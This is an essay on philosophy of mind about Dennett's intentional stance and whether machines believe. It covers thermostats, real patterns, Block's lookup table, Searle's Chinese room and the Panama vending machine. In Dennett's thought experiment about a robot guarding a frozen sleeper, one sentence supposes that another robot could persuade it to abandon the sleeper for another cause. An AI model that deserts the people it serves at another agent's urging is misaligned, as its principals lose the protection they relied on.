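Dennett first granted an ordinary thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the boiler is off and that turning it on will warm the room. He then called this too generous, since the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and replaced those words with letters. In this version, the thermostat believes that *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and that if it wants *A* to be more *F* it should do *K*. Connected to different equipment, the same control unit could keep water in a tank at the right level or regulate the speed of a train. So nothing inside the unit makes *F* mean "warm" rather than "full" or "fast".

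He then improved the device in stages:

1. It gets more ways of finding out about the temperature. An eye can recognise people who are huddled and shivering, and an ear lets them tell it how cold they are. Dennett pointed out that a general-purpose eye, as opposed to a mere detector of shivering, would need far more complicated machinery behind it.
2. It gets some facts about geography. If it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold.
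3. It gets more to do. It chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. A state that used to do nothing but trip a switch can now serve as a premise in many different decisions.

Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. Dennett also described this in terms borrowed from logic, treating the device's inner states as a system of symbols and rules. A "model" of the system is anything the symbols could stand for that would fit the whole system. The ordinary thermostat has many models, including the room, the tank and the train. The enriched one has fewer, and eventually only one is left in practice, though never in principle. We then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, partly because we cannot imagine anywhere else it would work.

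We can test this by trying to use the enriched thermostat for a water tank in a greenhouse. Wilting plants could stand in for shivering people, a desert in June for Winnipeg in December, and leaks for draughts. But the device's eye would see plants instead of people, and its list of fuel dealers would be no help in buying water. We would have to change nearly everything at once, including much of what is inside the device. An ordinary thermostat would carry on as before there, whereas the enriched one would detect the change and respond to it.

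Even so, a belief must be connected to a particular thing to be about it. The ordinary thermostat's state is about a certain boiler because somebody attached the thermostat to that boiler. Dennett said much the same of people. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the one in your cellar, not its duplicate on Putnam's imaginary planet, because of where you live.

Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat becomes something that really represents the world. The plain thermostat has a minimal representation, fancier thermostats and household robots have more demanding ones, and "finally you reach us". In his view, we first find that the intentional stance works for a system, and then interpret some of its inner states as representations because of their role in guiding what it does. We don't need to find the representations first to decide whether the system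 has beliefs.

The lack of a sharp boundary does not show that thermostats have beliefs. No single hair separates being bald from not being bald, yet some people are clearly bald. Searle could therefore accept every stage of the story and still say that the plain thermostat has no beliefs. He in fact went further, holding that connecting a computer program to cameras and motors adds nothing to its understanding. Dennett's story works better against someone who thinks that one particular component turns a mechanism into a believer, since that person should be able to say which one. The story also explains why the thermostat is such a poor believer, which McCarthy's list of three beliefs does not.

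### What the Martians would miss

The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested applying the thermostat case to people. He imagined Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. Where we see brokers and buildings on Wall Street, they see swarms of particles, and they can calculate the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without supposing that anybody believes anything. If we count as believers only because it is useful to treat us as believers, then for the Martians we are not believers.

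Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in the same way. A Martian who does not see this has not understood what happened, just as nobody understands a car engine without realising that various kinds of spark plug will work in it. The Martians could presumably calculate each alternative and find that the market did the same thing every time. But they would need the idea of ordering shares to say what the alternatives had in common.

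Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They hear Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and ask him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a huge number of physical events, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. He cannot understand how the Earthling made the same prediction from so little information.

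Someone in Dennett's Oxford audience objected that a Martian who included the Earthling in his calculations would have foreseen the Earthling's prediction too. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that this lump of matter had produced a true sentence about a car it had no contact with. He also noticed that a Martian who bets against an Earthling already treats him as having beliefs and a desire to win. So the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they fail to apply them to us.

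### Bars hidden in noise

Dennett called what the Martians miss a "real pattern". Ten years later, in *Real Patterns* (1991), he tried to explain what makes a pattern real, using six pictures labelled A to F. The same program printed them all, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Along each row it alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black squares that Dennett called "bar code". It also adds random noise. D has only 1% noise, and its squares are almost perfect. B has 10%, A and C have 25%, E has 33%, and F has 50%, which leaves no squares that anyone can see.

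We could send somebody an exact copy of one of these pictures by sending 1 for each black dot and 0 for each white dot, in order. This "bit map" takes 900 bits and works for any picture. Or we could send the rule for printing the squares and then list the dots that break it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett adapted this definition to say that a pattern is real if it allows the data to be described in fewer bits than the bit map takes, even if nobody ever discovers that description.

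Suppose that, for picture D, stating the rule takes 40 bits and stating the number of exceptions takes 10. With 1% noise, about nine of the 900 dots have the wrong colour. Giving the position of each takes 10 bits, which is enough to distinguish 1,024 positions. The whole message takes 40 + 10 + (9 × 10) = 140 bits, a saving of 760.

The same method fails for B, which has about 90 exceptions and would need 950 bits. A better method is to imagine a numbered catalogue of every possible set of 90 dots and send only the number of the right set. This takes log<sub>2</sub> of the number of ways of choosing 90 dots from 900, or about 418 bits. With the same 50 bits for the rule and the number of exceptions, the totals are as follows:

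| Picture | Noise | Wrong dots | Bits if we list the exceptions | Bits if we use the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 140 | 120 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 950 | 468 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,300 | 775 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 3,020 | 868 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,550 | 945 |

The catalogue is shorter than the bit map for every picture except F, which agrees with Dennett's verdict that bar code is a real pattern in A to E. But it saves only 32 bits for E, and would have saved nothing if the rule had taken 80 bits to state instead of 40. So whether a faint pattern counts as real may depend on the language we state the rule in, which is awkward for a definition that was supposed to be objective. The difficulty is less serious where the saving is enormous, as Dennett thought it was for people.

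We can't save bits by sending just the name "F". Dennett pointed out that a general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and such names would be as long as the bit maps. F may still contain a real pattern under his definition, because its noise came from a computer's "random number generator", and Dennett noted that the output of such a generator has a short description. If the whole program was short enough, we could send the program instead of the picture.

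For many purposes, we can describe a picture as a bar code with 25% noise instead of copying it exactly, and then A and C count as the same. Similarly, we can say that a broker ordered 500 shares and ignore how he moved his fingers.

The definition also helps with the lectern. "It doesn't move" sums up an hour of watching it. Adding that the lectern wants to remain at the centre of civilisation makes the description longer but no more accurate. Describing the thermostat in terms of three beliefs and a goal is about as concise as saying that the heating goes on below one temperature and off above another.

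### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway invented. It consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on next. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. These rules are the complete physics of this world, and an observer who applies them never makes a wrong prediction.

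Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one square diagonally. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps. The cells themselves don't move, but an observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a great deal without calculating what each cell will do, as long as no stray debris interferes.

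We could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such objects. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. With cells a millimetre across, the screen would be about three kilometres wide. Dennett imagined such a computer playing chess against itself. We could predict its next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Or we could ask what White's best move is, and work out which stream of gliders stands for that move. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but we could do it in our heads.

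Nothing in the Game of Life is hidden, so whatever makes the chess description work must be in the cells. Yet somebody could watch the cells for years without suspecting any chess was going on.

McCarthy had used the Game of Life to make a related point in 1979. He imagined robots built out of its cells that know its rules and its starting position. They can simulate their world, but only more slowly than it unfolds, so they never catch up with the present. They also can't have a faster method that works for every arrangement of cells, because a robot could then predict its own next action and do something else. McCarthy thought, without offering a proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and goals to the others. If he was right, Nozick's Martians could exist only outside the world they predict, because anyone living in it would need something like the intentional stance.

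### Real, fictional or something between

Stich recounts that before Dennett talked about beliefs as real, he called them "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action, and that within two pages of one book he promised to legitimise beliefs and announced that he was legislating them out of existence. Stich thought the two statements could be reconciled, because Dennett wanted to replace our messy everyday notion of belief with a tidier one. But Dennett's habit of making bold claims and then taking them back exasperated him.

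Dennett later compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith considered centres of gravity useful fictions because, strictly speaking, the Earth and the Moon do not attract each other as two points. Dretske thought they were perfectly real. Dennett answered that we can define any number of such points. One is his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but useless. Centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help us describe real forces, and he thought beliefs deserved it for a similar reason.

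A fiction presumably can't cause anything, so Dennett also had to explain how beliefs could have effects. He gave the example of a restaurant window sign reading "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will come to believe there is a free lunch. Changing the colour of the letters would matter much less than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean. He thought this was enough to show that the belief affects what happens.

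Fodor wanted more than this. Dennett takes him to hold that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour comes from a similar but cleaner pattern of sentences in the brain. The six pictures were made this way, since the program contained a perfect rule and then added noise to the result.

Dennett produced a similar pattern from black dots, which he scattered so that they were densest around five points along each row and thinned out gradually between them. Then he placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random on the picture and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. After many repetitions, fairly sharp bars appeared, although no rule had specified their edges. He suggested that beliefs may likewise seem to have sharp outlines because we express them in separate words, while what goes on in the brain is much less tidy.

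This shows that Fodor's explanation is not the only possible one, but it doesn't show that his explanation is wrong. In 1981 Dennett himself expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct. The brain copes with an almost unlimited number of new situations using a limited number of cells, and human language was the only known model of a system that could do this. Even then he insisted that people's behaviour would show the pattern whether or not their brains contained anything like sentences.

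The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we would stop talking about beliefs, as chemists gave up alchemy. Dennett agreed that a detailed enough description of the brain would be more accurate, but thought it might be so long that it was hardly an improvement on the bit map. Similarly, scientists and engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most purposes, although Einstein's is more accurate.

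Rorty thought that the pattern was only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett imagined Rorty arguing that people who explain one another by beliefs agree that the method works mainly because they encourage one another to think so. Dennett replied that astrologers also encourage one another and see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others". This seems a good answer to the suggestion that the success is an illusion, but it does not settle whether beliefs are the only way to describe what makes the predictions succeed.

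### Two interpreters of one person

Davidson agreed with Dennett that beliefs are real because the pattern in behaviour is real. He also accepted Quine's view that two ways of interpreting a person could be equally good, with nothing to decide between them. But he thought this was no more worrying than our being able to give the same temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius.

Dennett thought that two interpretations could differ by more than this. In his example, Brown and Jones agree about most of Ella's beliefs and desires, and both usually predict her behavior correctly. But Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones may attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concluded that the patterns Brown and Jones see could both be real, and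 that there might be no deeper fact about which one captures Ella's real beliefs.

Suppose Brown and Jones make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 900 and get 870 of those right. They disagree on the other 100, and each gets 50 of those right. Each has been right 920 times, and neither can improve his record by studying which of them was right on which question. This is the kind of stalemate Dennett had in mind. But on the 100 disputed questions, neither man has done better than a coin toss. A supporter of Davidson could say that only the part they agree on is a real pattern, and that we have no reason to believe what either of them adds. Dennett's case is stronger if the questions have more than two possible answers. If there were ten, and each man got 40 of the 100 disputed questions right, both would be doing much better than chance, even though they disagreed on every one.

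Dennett thought that some interpretations are wrong. We can refute a wrong one by forcing its defender to invent ever more fanciful excuses, for example that Ella thought the bullets in the gun were chocolates wrapped in foil.

McCarthy doubted that radically different but equally good interpretations of a machine would turn up in practice. He compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram, a message in code. We can't usually prove that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. He added that if there were rival interpretations of our acquaintances, we would have noticed. Dennett cited this comparison in 1981 and called the danger of rival interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings taken as a whole. He made an exception for people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, and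 thought there may be no fact about exactly what such people believe.

A thermostat has only three states, too few to settle what they represent. They could equally well represent how warm a room is, how full a tank is or how fast a train is going, and we can tell which only from what the thermostat is wired to.

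## Machines that behave like thinkers but work by table or remote control

A thermostat does too little for most people to call it a believer. Three philosophers instead described things that behave just like a thinking person but, they argued, have no thoughts. If they were right about even one of these cases, Dennett's criterion for being a believer is too easy to meet.

### Block's list of conversations

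In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, set out to refute the view that intelligence is a capacity to behave in certain ways. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He began by improving Turing's test, because human judges are easy to fool and may be prejudiced against machines. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. So Block dropped the judge and considered the view that a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

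The view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour survives the usual objections to behaviourism. A stoic can be in pain without showing it, and an actor can show pain without feeling it, so pain is not a kind of behaviour. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, though Block described a machine that could.

Two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing all those in which the second person always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. Suppose a judge types "Have you any pets?" The machine finds every conversation on the list that begins with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "A cat called Max." The judge asks how old Max is.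 The machine then finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It will not call Max a dog for no reason, because the programmers left out conversations in which Aunt Bertha does that.

The argument depends on the premise that this machine does not think. Block expected us to accept that premise once we knew how the machine worked, and said that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He called the second claim psychologism.

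To show that we already think this way, Block told a story that a colleague had assured him was true. A man plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Once we learn how he does it, we stop thinking he is a genius.

Block argued that if engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, its intelligence is its own and not just its makers', as ours is our own although our parents helped to produce it. But when the table machine makes a pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block added that the machine would be no more intelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort.

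Block ruled out only one way of producing sensible replies, and he did not require thinkers to work as we do. If we had traded and argued with Martians for years and then discovered that their psychological mechanisms were quite different from ours, he argued, it would be chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. He admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" of processing that the machine lacks, but he thought he didn't have to, since we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

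### Peacocke's puppet

Block thought that a similar machine could control a robot in every situation a person might meet. He argued that nothing would be lost if a creature's eyes delivered a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such series of a given length, though the number is large even for a single picture. The pictures in Dennett's *Real Patterns* had 900 dots each, and there are 2<sup>900</sup>, or about 10<sup>271</sup>, possible pictures of that size.

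In *Sense and Content* (1983), the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a human body that has no brain and is controlled from Mars by a computer. The Martians have given the computer an enormous but finite list of what a typical human would do, given a particular past and present stimulation. The body therefore acts exactly as a person would in any situation. Peacocke concluded that it has no beliefs or desires and is only a puppet. His argument depends on the premise that following such a list cannot give the body beliefs, however well it acts. If so, an interpreter who makes perfect sense of the body's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it is still mistaken.

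The example combines a list with remote control, and remote control alone proves little. In 1978 Dennett published a story in which surgeons put his brain in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. He goes on thinking, though he is no longer sure where he is. Suppose instead that a Martian watches through the Body's eyes and decides from moment to moment what it will do. The thoughts behind the Body's behavior are then the Martian's, and the Martian could make the Body propose marriage without either of them being in love.

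Block made a similar point about a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. But nobody hears the questions put to Block's table machine, and no Martian has to attend to what happens to the Body in Peacocke's example, so both cases depend on the list.

### How long the list would be

With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000 choices for each word of a conversation. The number of possible strings of 100 words is therefore

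20,000<sup>100</sup> = 2<sup>100</sup> × 10<sup>400</sup> ≈ 10<sup>430</sup>.

Nearly all of these are gibberish. But even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> strings. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If we could write a whole conversation on each atom, we would need 10<sup>20</sup> universes to hold the list, and it would cover only a few minutes' typing.

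Block also described a smaller version, in which the programmers write only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The conversations then form a tree that branches only on the judge's turns. If the judge types half of the 100 words, the tree has 10<sup>50</sup> branches, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. But a conversation of 200 words brings the number back to 10<sup>100</sup>, and one of 2,000 words, about an hour's typing, to 10<sup>1000</sup>.

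Judges in a Turing test can type nonsense. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) limited them to 85 words at a time, mostly from a list of 10,000 common words, and still counted more than 10<sup>367</sup> possible inputs for a single turn. Over 50 exchanges, the tree of possible conversations would have more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> branches.

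### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Dennett raised the problem of size in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati. A lookup table large enough to pass an open-ended test cannot exist, so any machine that passes must work some other way. He seems to be right that this makes passing good evidence of thought.

Suppose somebody builds the largest table the universe could hold, with one branch for each of its roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A judge who types 100 words, choosing unpredictably among ten sensible words each time, can take the conversation in 10<sup>100</sup> directions. The table covers at most one in 10<sup>20</sup> of them, so the judge will almost certainly reach a point where it has no reply. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) takes up the same puzzle. Philosophers generally regard the test as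 hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet it is hard not to feel that a machine that passed it would be intelligent.

Block, however, was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, not about what counts as evidence for it, so he needed only a machine that we can describe without contradiction. He granted that the number of conversations would be astronomical, and gave his own estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup>. He also imagined a universe where matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons write out the tapes. He argued that human psychology could be just the same there, and that the machine's being possible would not make it any more intelligent.

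This reply seems good. Suppose everything in the universe that looked like gold was gold. Looking like gold would then be perfect evidence that something is gold, but it would not be what makes it gold.

How much the size of the table matters depends on the claim being defended. As McDermott recounts, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. On their reading, he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that did well in his game would be thinking, and a machine that could not exist is no objection to that. Dennett cannot answer the objection as easily, because he held that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable in a certain way.

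In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett gave a more general reason for distrusting cases like Block's. He argued that people who have to make a program run must keep their imagination within limits of time and space, and their results often disappoint them, while philosophers are hardly ever surprised by their own thought experiments. He warned against mistaking a failure of imagination for a proof of impossibility, citing Descartes as an example. Descartes was sure that no machine could respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, but he knew only clockwork machines and could not seriously have considered millions of tiny gears spinning millions of times a second.

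Block's premise does not seem to depend on picturing 10<sup>1000</sup> branches, which nobody can do. A table that covered only three-word conversations would clearly not think, and making it longer adds more entries of the same kind.

Dennett also proposed an amendment under which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly *and* does so in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the work. The second condition came from the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had said that intelligence must avoid this explosion. Block answered, surely rightly, that the amendment concedes psychologism because it places a condition on the inner process.

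Block also thought the amendment was bad. If it only requires delaying the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it requires avoiding the explosion entirely, human beings might not qualify, because our brains may only delay it too. He suspected there were other counterexamples, such as a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly without any explosion, but Block thought it would be working out what you would do rather than thinking your thoughts. He admitted that he had not fully argued for this, and his verdict on the table machine is easier to accept.

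### A table made from a mind

McDermott attacked the premise itself, starting with Block's story of how the list came to exist. Suppose an actor, pretending to be Aunt Bertha, answers the judge directly. Then suppose a crowd of actors prepares an answer to everything the judge might say next, and bigger crowds work two remarks ahead, then three. The judge is still talking to actors, but after a longer delay. McDermott could find no point at which lengthening the delay would change this, so a judge whose answers came from a table written in advance would also be talking to the team that wrote it.

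McDermott then suggested a way to make the table without actors. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. In an hour, the program can go through only finitely many states. Another program could trace every path it might take and write them all out as a tree. The tree would be what he called an "optimized" version of the model, equally intelligent but limited to an hour. If we are willing to say the model believes it has a cat, he argued, we should say the same of the tree.

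McDermott's argument shows that a reply from a table may make sense because something very like thinking went into making the table. But that thinking seems to have ended before the judge begins the test. Similarly, someone who has worked out a multiplication table and later looks up 7 × 8 in it is no longer multiplying.

The rewriting also loses the ability to store a fact once and reuse it. In one of McDermott's examples, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program stores the name in one place and retrieves it whenever it needs it. The tree instead needs separate sets of branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, each of which repeats nearly everything in the others. McDermott mentioned this to show why shortcuts would turn the table into a different kind of program, but it also suggests that Block's missing "richness" might be this kind of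 reusable memory, since no state of the tree serves to remember the judge's name in more than one place.

### Searle's room

Searle's argument allows the computer to run any program, not just a table, so objections about how many conversations a table would have to hold do not affect it. His example was a program that Roger Schank's group had written at Yale to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

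Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch and a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

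Searle's argument depends on two premises, that he understands no Chinese in the room and that he has everything a computer gets from running the program. He concluded that nothing can understand a language just by running a program. In his terms, a program has syntax, or rules for arranging symbols, but no semantics, which would give the symbols meaning.

Many people replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

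This answer assumes that no part of a person can understand what the person does not, which an interpretivist might doubt. Suppose we ask the man who has memorised the rules whether he is hungry. He says in English that he is starving, but when asked in Chinese he follows the rules and writes that he has just had noodles. Someone who knew both languages would find two sets of apparent beliefs in one body, with neither affecting the other. Searle thought that only one set was real, because only the English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. An interpretivist would say, on the same sort of evidence, that whoever or whatever is answering in Chinese also knows what the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to. Searle's critics could therefore accuse him of assuming what he had to prove, which is the charge he made against them.

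Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion without proving it. He thought Searle discouraged us from noticing how much memory and knowledge of the world the program would need. If one answer took a trillion steps, a man carrying out one step a second would need nearly 32,000 years to produce it. The scale of the work is a reason to distrust our first impression of the room. Searle could reply that he was asking what the steps mean to whoever carries them out, and that more steps of the same sort would not add meaning.

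Block did not accept Searle's conclusion either. He thought that a system that shuffles symbols can be intelligent, even if little people inside it do the shuffling, as long as the system's states affect one another the way our mental states do.

### Cameras and legs

Some of Searle's critics at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that this would give the symbols causal connections to the things they apply to. Searle remarked that these critics had already conceded that thinking is more than handling symbols, but he did not think the robot helped. He imagined himself inside it in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this.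 He follows the rules as before and understands nothing. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

Sellars's robot is a good test of this answer. It printed K for a boulder, M for a shed and GO M 50 E when it was about to drive to the shed. Suppose we replace the circuits between its scanner and its motors with Searle. He receives the slips marked K 20 E and M 50 E, looks up the rules and hands out GO M 50 E. The robot still curves round the boulder and stops in the shed. If the farmer moves the shed, the figure after M changes and the robot stops somewhere else. The entries still picture the field, because all their connections to it are still in place.

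Searle doesn't know that M has anything to do with sheds, but the circuits he replaced worked without that knowledge too. His ignorance also doesn't affect the translation of M as "shed", which depends on the mark's role in the whole robot. The robot may still not think, but Searle's ignorance of what it is doing can't be the reason.

On Sellars's account, the robot can make all three kinds of move, while the original room can move only from words to other words. The presence of a hamburger never causes the room to produce its symbol for "hamburger", and the symbol never leads anyone to eat one. The robot's camera adds moves from perception to words, and its legs add moves from words to action.

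Searle also considered a robot whose computer copied the workings of a human brain and whose behaviour was just like ours. He agreed that we would find it "irresistible" to credit this robot with thoughts if we knew nothing more about it. But he said we would have no reason to do so once we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. We credit dogs with thoughts, he argued, partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are.

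But having another explanation for a machine's behavior can't be enough to show that it doesn't think. A complete account of a dog's nerves would also explain the dog's behavior, and Searle would not have concluded that dogs have no thoughts. He also relied on the claim that brains have causal powers that programs lack. He said other materials might have these powers too, and that science would have to find out, just as it might find out whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

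Dennett complained that Searle never specified what these powers were. A chemist can test whether a new material photosynthesises by checking whether it makes sugar in sunlight. But if behaviour cannot show that a machine understands, it is hard to say what a scientist should look for in one made of unfamiliar parts.

### What an interpreter has to add

If we want only evidence of thought, the behavioural test doesn't need a theory of inner processes. We only need to make the conversation long and unpredictable, and check that nobody is supplying the answers by radio or has seen the questions in advance. The last check matters for language models because their training text may have included the questions. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, therefore start from the hypothesis that such a model works like Block's machine and ask whether the evidence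 refutes it.

An interpretivist who wants to say what thought *is* has a harder choice. "She talks like a kindly aunt who is fond of her cat" is a much shorter description of the machine's replies than the table, even if it leaves out the exact words. The pattern is therefore real by the definition in *Real Patterns*, and Dennett's criterion seems to make the machine a believer. An interpretivist could consistently accept this and call Block's premise a prejudice, but would then have to credit the machine with remembering the judge's name even though none of its states functions as a memory.

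It seems better to add the small requirement that some of the system's inner states play the same role in many different situations, as the stored name does in an ordinary program. Dennett's enriched thermostat met this requirement once one of its states could serve as a premise in many decisions. The requirement excludes Block's machine and Peacocke's puppet, but it does not exclude a robot merely for running a program or having a man inside it. It also does not specify whether the states are sentences, circuits or nerve cells.

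The requirement would rarely change a verdict, because a system with a separate instruction for every occasion would be too large to fit in the universe. But it means that Dennett's criterion was too weak. Whether a machine uses its states in this way is a fact about its internal workings that an engineer could discover. The machine's conversation alone does not logically guarantee it. The interpreter can still decide *which* beliefs the machine has by making sense of what it does.

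## A vending machine, a survival robot and where meaning comes from

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett 1988) is Dennett's fullest argument that there may be no deeper fact about what a machine or a person means. It grew out of a conversation with Fodor about how a state can misrepresent something. Dennett suggested starting with a very simple case, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless metal disc). Fodor immediately said that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality. Until then, Dennett had assumed that Fodor was on his side.

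### The same machine in Panama

An American soft-drink machine contains a device that tests coins. When somebody puts in a quarter, the device goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain slugs also put the device into Q, and an engineer could explain both cases equally well using physics. A more sensitive device would reject more slugs, but the fraud is too rare for the owners to pay for one.

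Dennett argues that Q is a state of detecting quarters, and accepting a slug is a mistake, only because of the intentions of the people who design, own and use the device. Without those intentions, nothing would make this description more correct than saying that Q detects quarters-or-slugs and makes no mistakes.

Now suppose somebody ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. They have the same size, weight and composition, and differ only in the design stamped on them, which the device does not check. It therefore works in Panama without any adjustment, but different coins count as errors:

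| Coin that puts the device into Q | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | error |
| Quarter-balboa | error | correct |
| Slug | error | error |

The device's first balboa in Panama is a harder case. Suppose its counter has already recorded more than a million quarters. Dennett agreed with Millikan that whether the device is now mistaking a balboa for another quarter depends on why it is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it accepts balboas, it has identified the coin correctly, even if he forgot to reset the counter. If it arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing. Once somebody notices that it is useful for accepting balboas and keeps it for that purpose, later acceptances will mean that a balboa is present.

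Fodor could accept all this as a convenient way of talking about a machine that doesn't really mean anything, but Dennett said the same about people. He imagined a planet whose "schmorses" look just like horses but belong to a different species. We move a man, Jones, there without telling him, and he sees a schmorse. Does he wrongly believe that he sees a horse, or rightly believe that he sees a schmorse? Calling it a "horse" doesn't settle the question, since the locals use that word for schmorses too. Fodor and Searle would say there is a fact about which belief he has, if either, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thought we can only ask which interpretation makes better sense of Jones, and that sometimes neither does.

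Jones differs from the coin tester in an obvious way. If we told him what we had done, he would want to revise some of his beliefs, and he could tell us which. The coin tester has no beliefs about its own states and no plans that depend on them, but Dennett's other machine has both.

### A robot to guard a sleeper

Dennett imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and can do so only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection, and your great-great-grandchildren may not want to provide them. You could install it somewhere with plenty of sun and water, but somebody might build a motorway there. Instead, you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move out of danger and look for energy.

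You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It will meet other robots guarding other sleepers, and must work out when to compete with them and when to cooperate. In 2190, it might agree to help another robot mend a dam in return for electricity. The dam didn't exist when you went to sleep, and you never considered whether to trust the other robot. Your robot may choose badly, and Dennett allows that another robot might even persuade it to abandon you for some other cause.

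To manage all this, the robot would need to monitor its own states, and it could tell us what it took them to mean. Dennett thought its reports would probably be the best evidence we could easily get of what those states meant. But anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot merely behaves *as if* it were planning to mend a dam.

Dennett thought that this verdict would apply to us too. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as "survival machines" for their genes, which cannot look after themselves any more than the sleeper can. The argument is:

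1. The robot's goals, and so the meaning of its states, derive from the purposes of its builder.
2. Our goals, and so the meaning of our thoughts, derive in the same way from natural selection, which shaped us as it did because this helped our ancestors' genes to survive.
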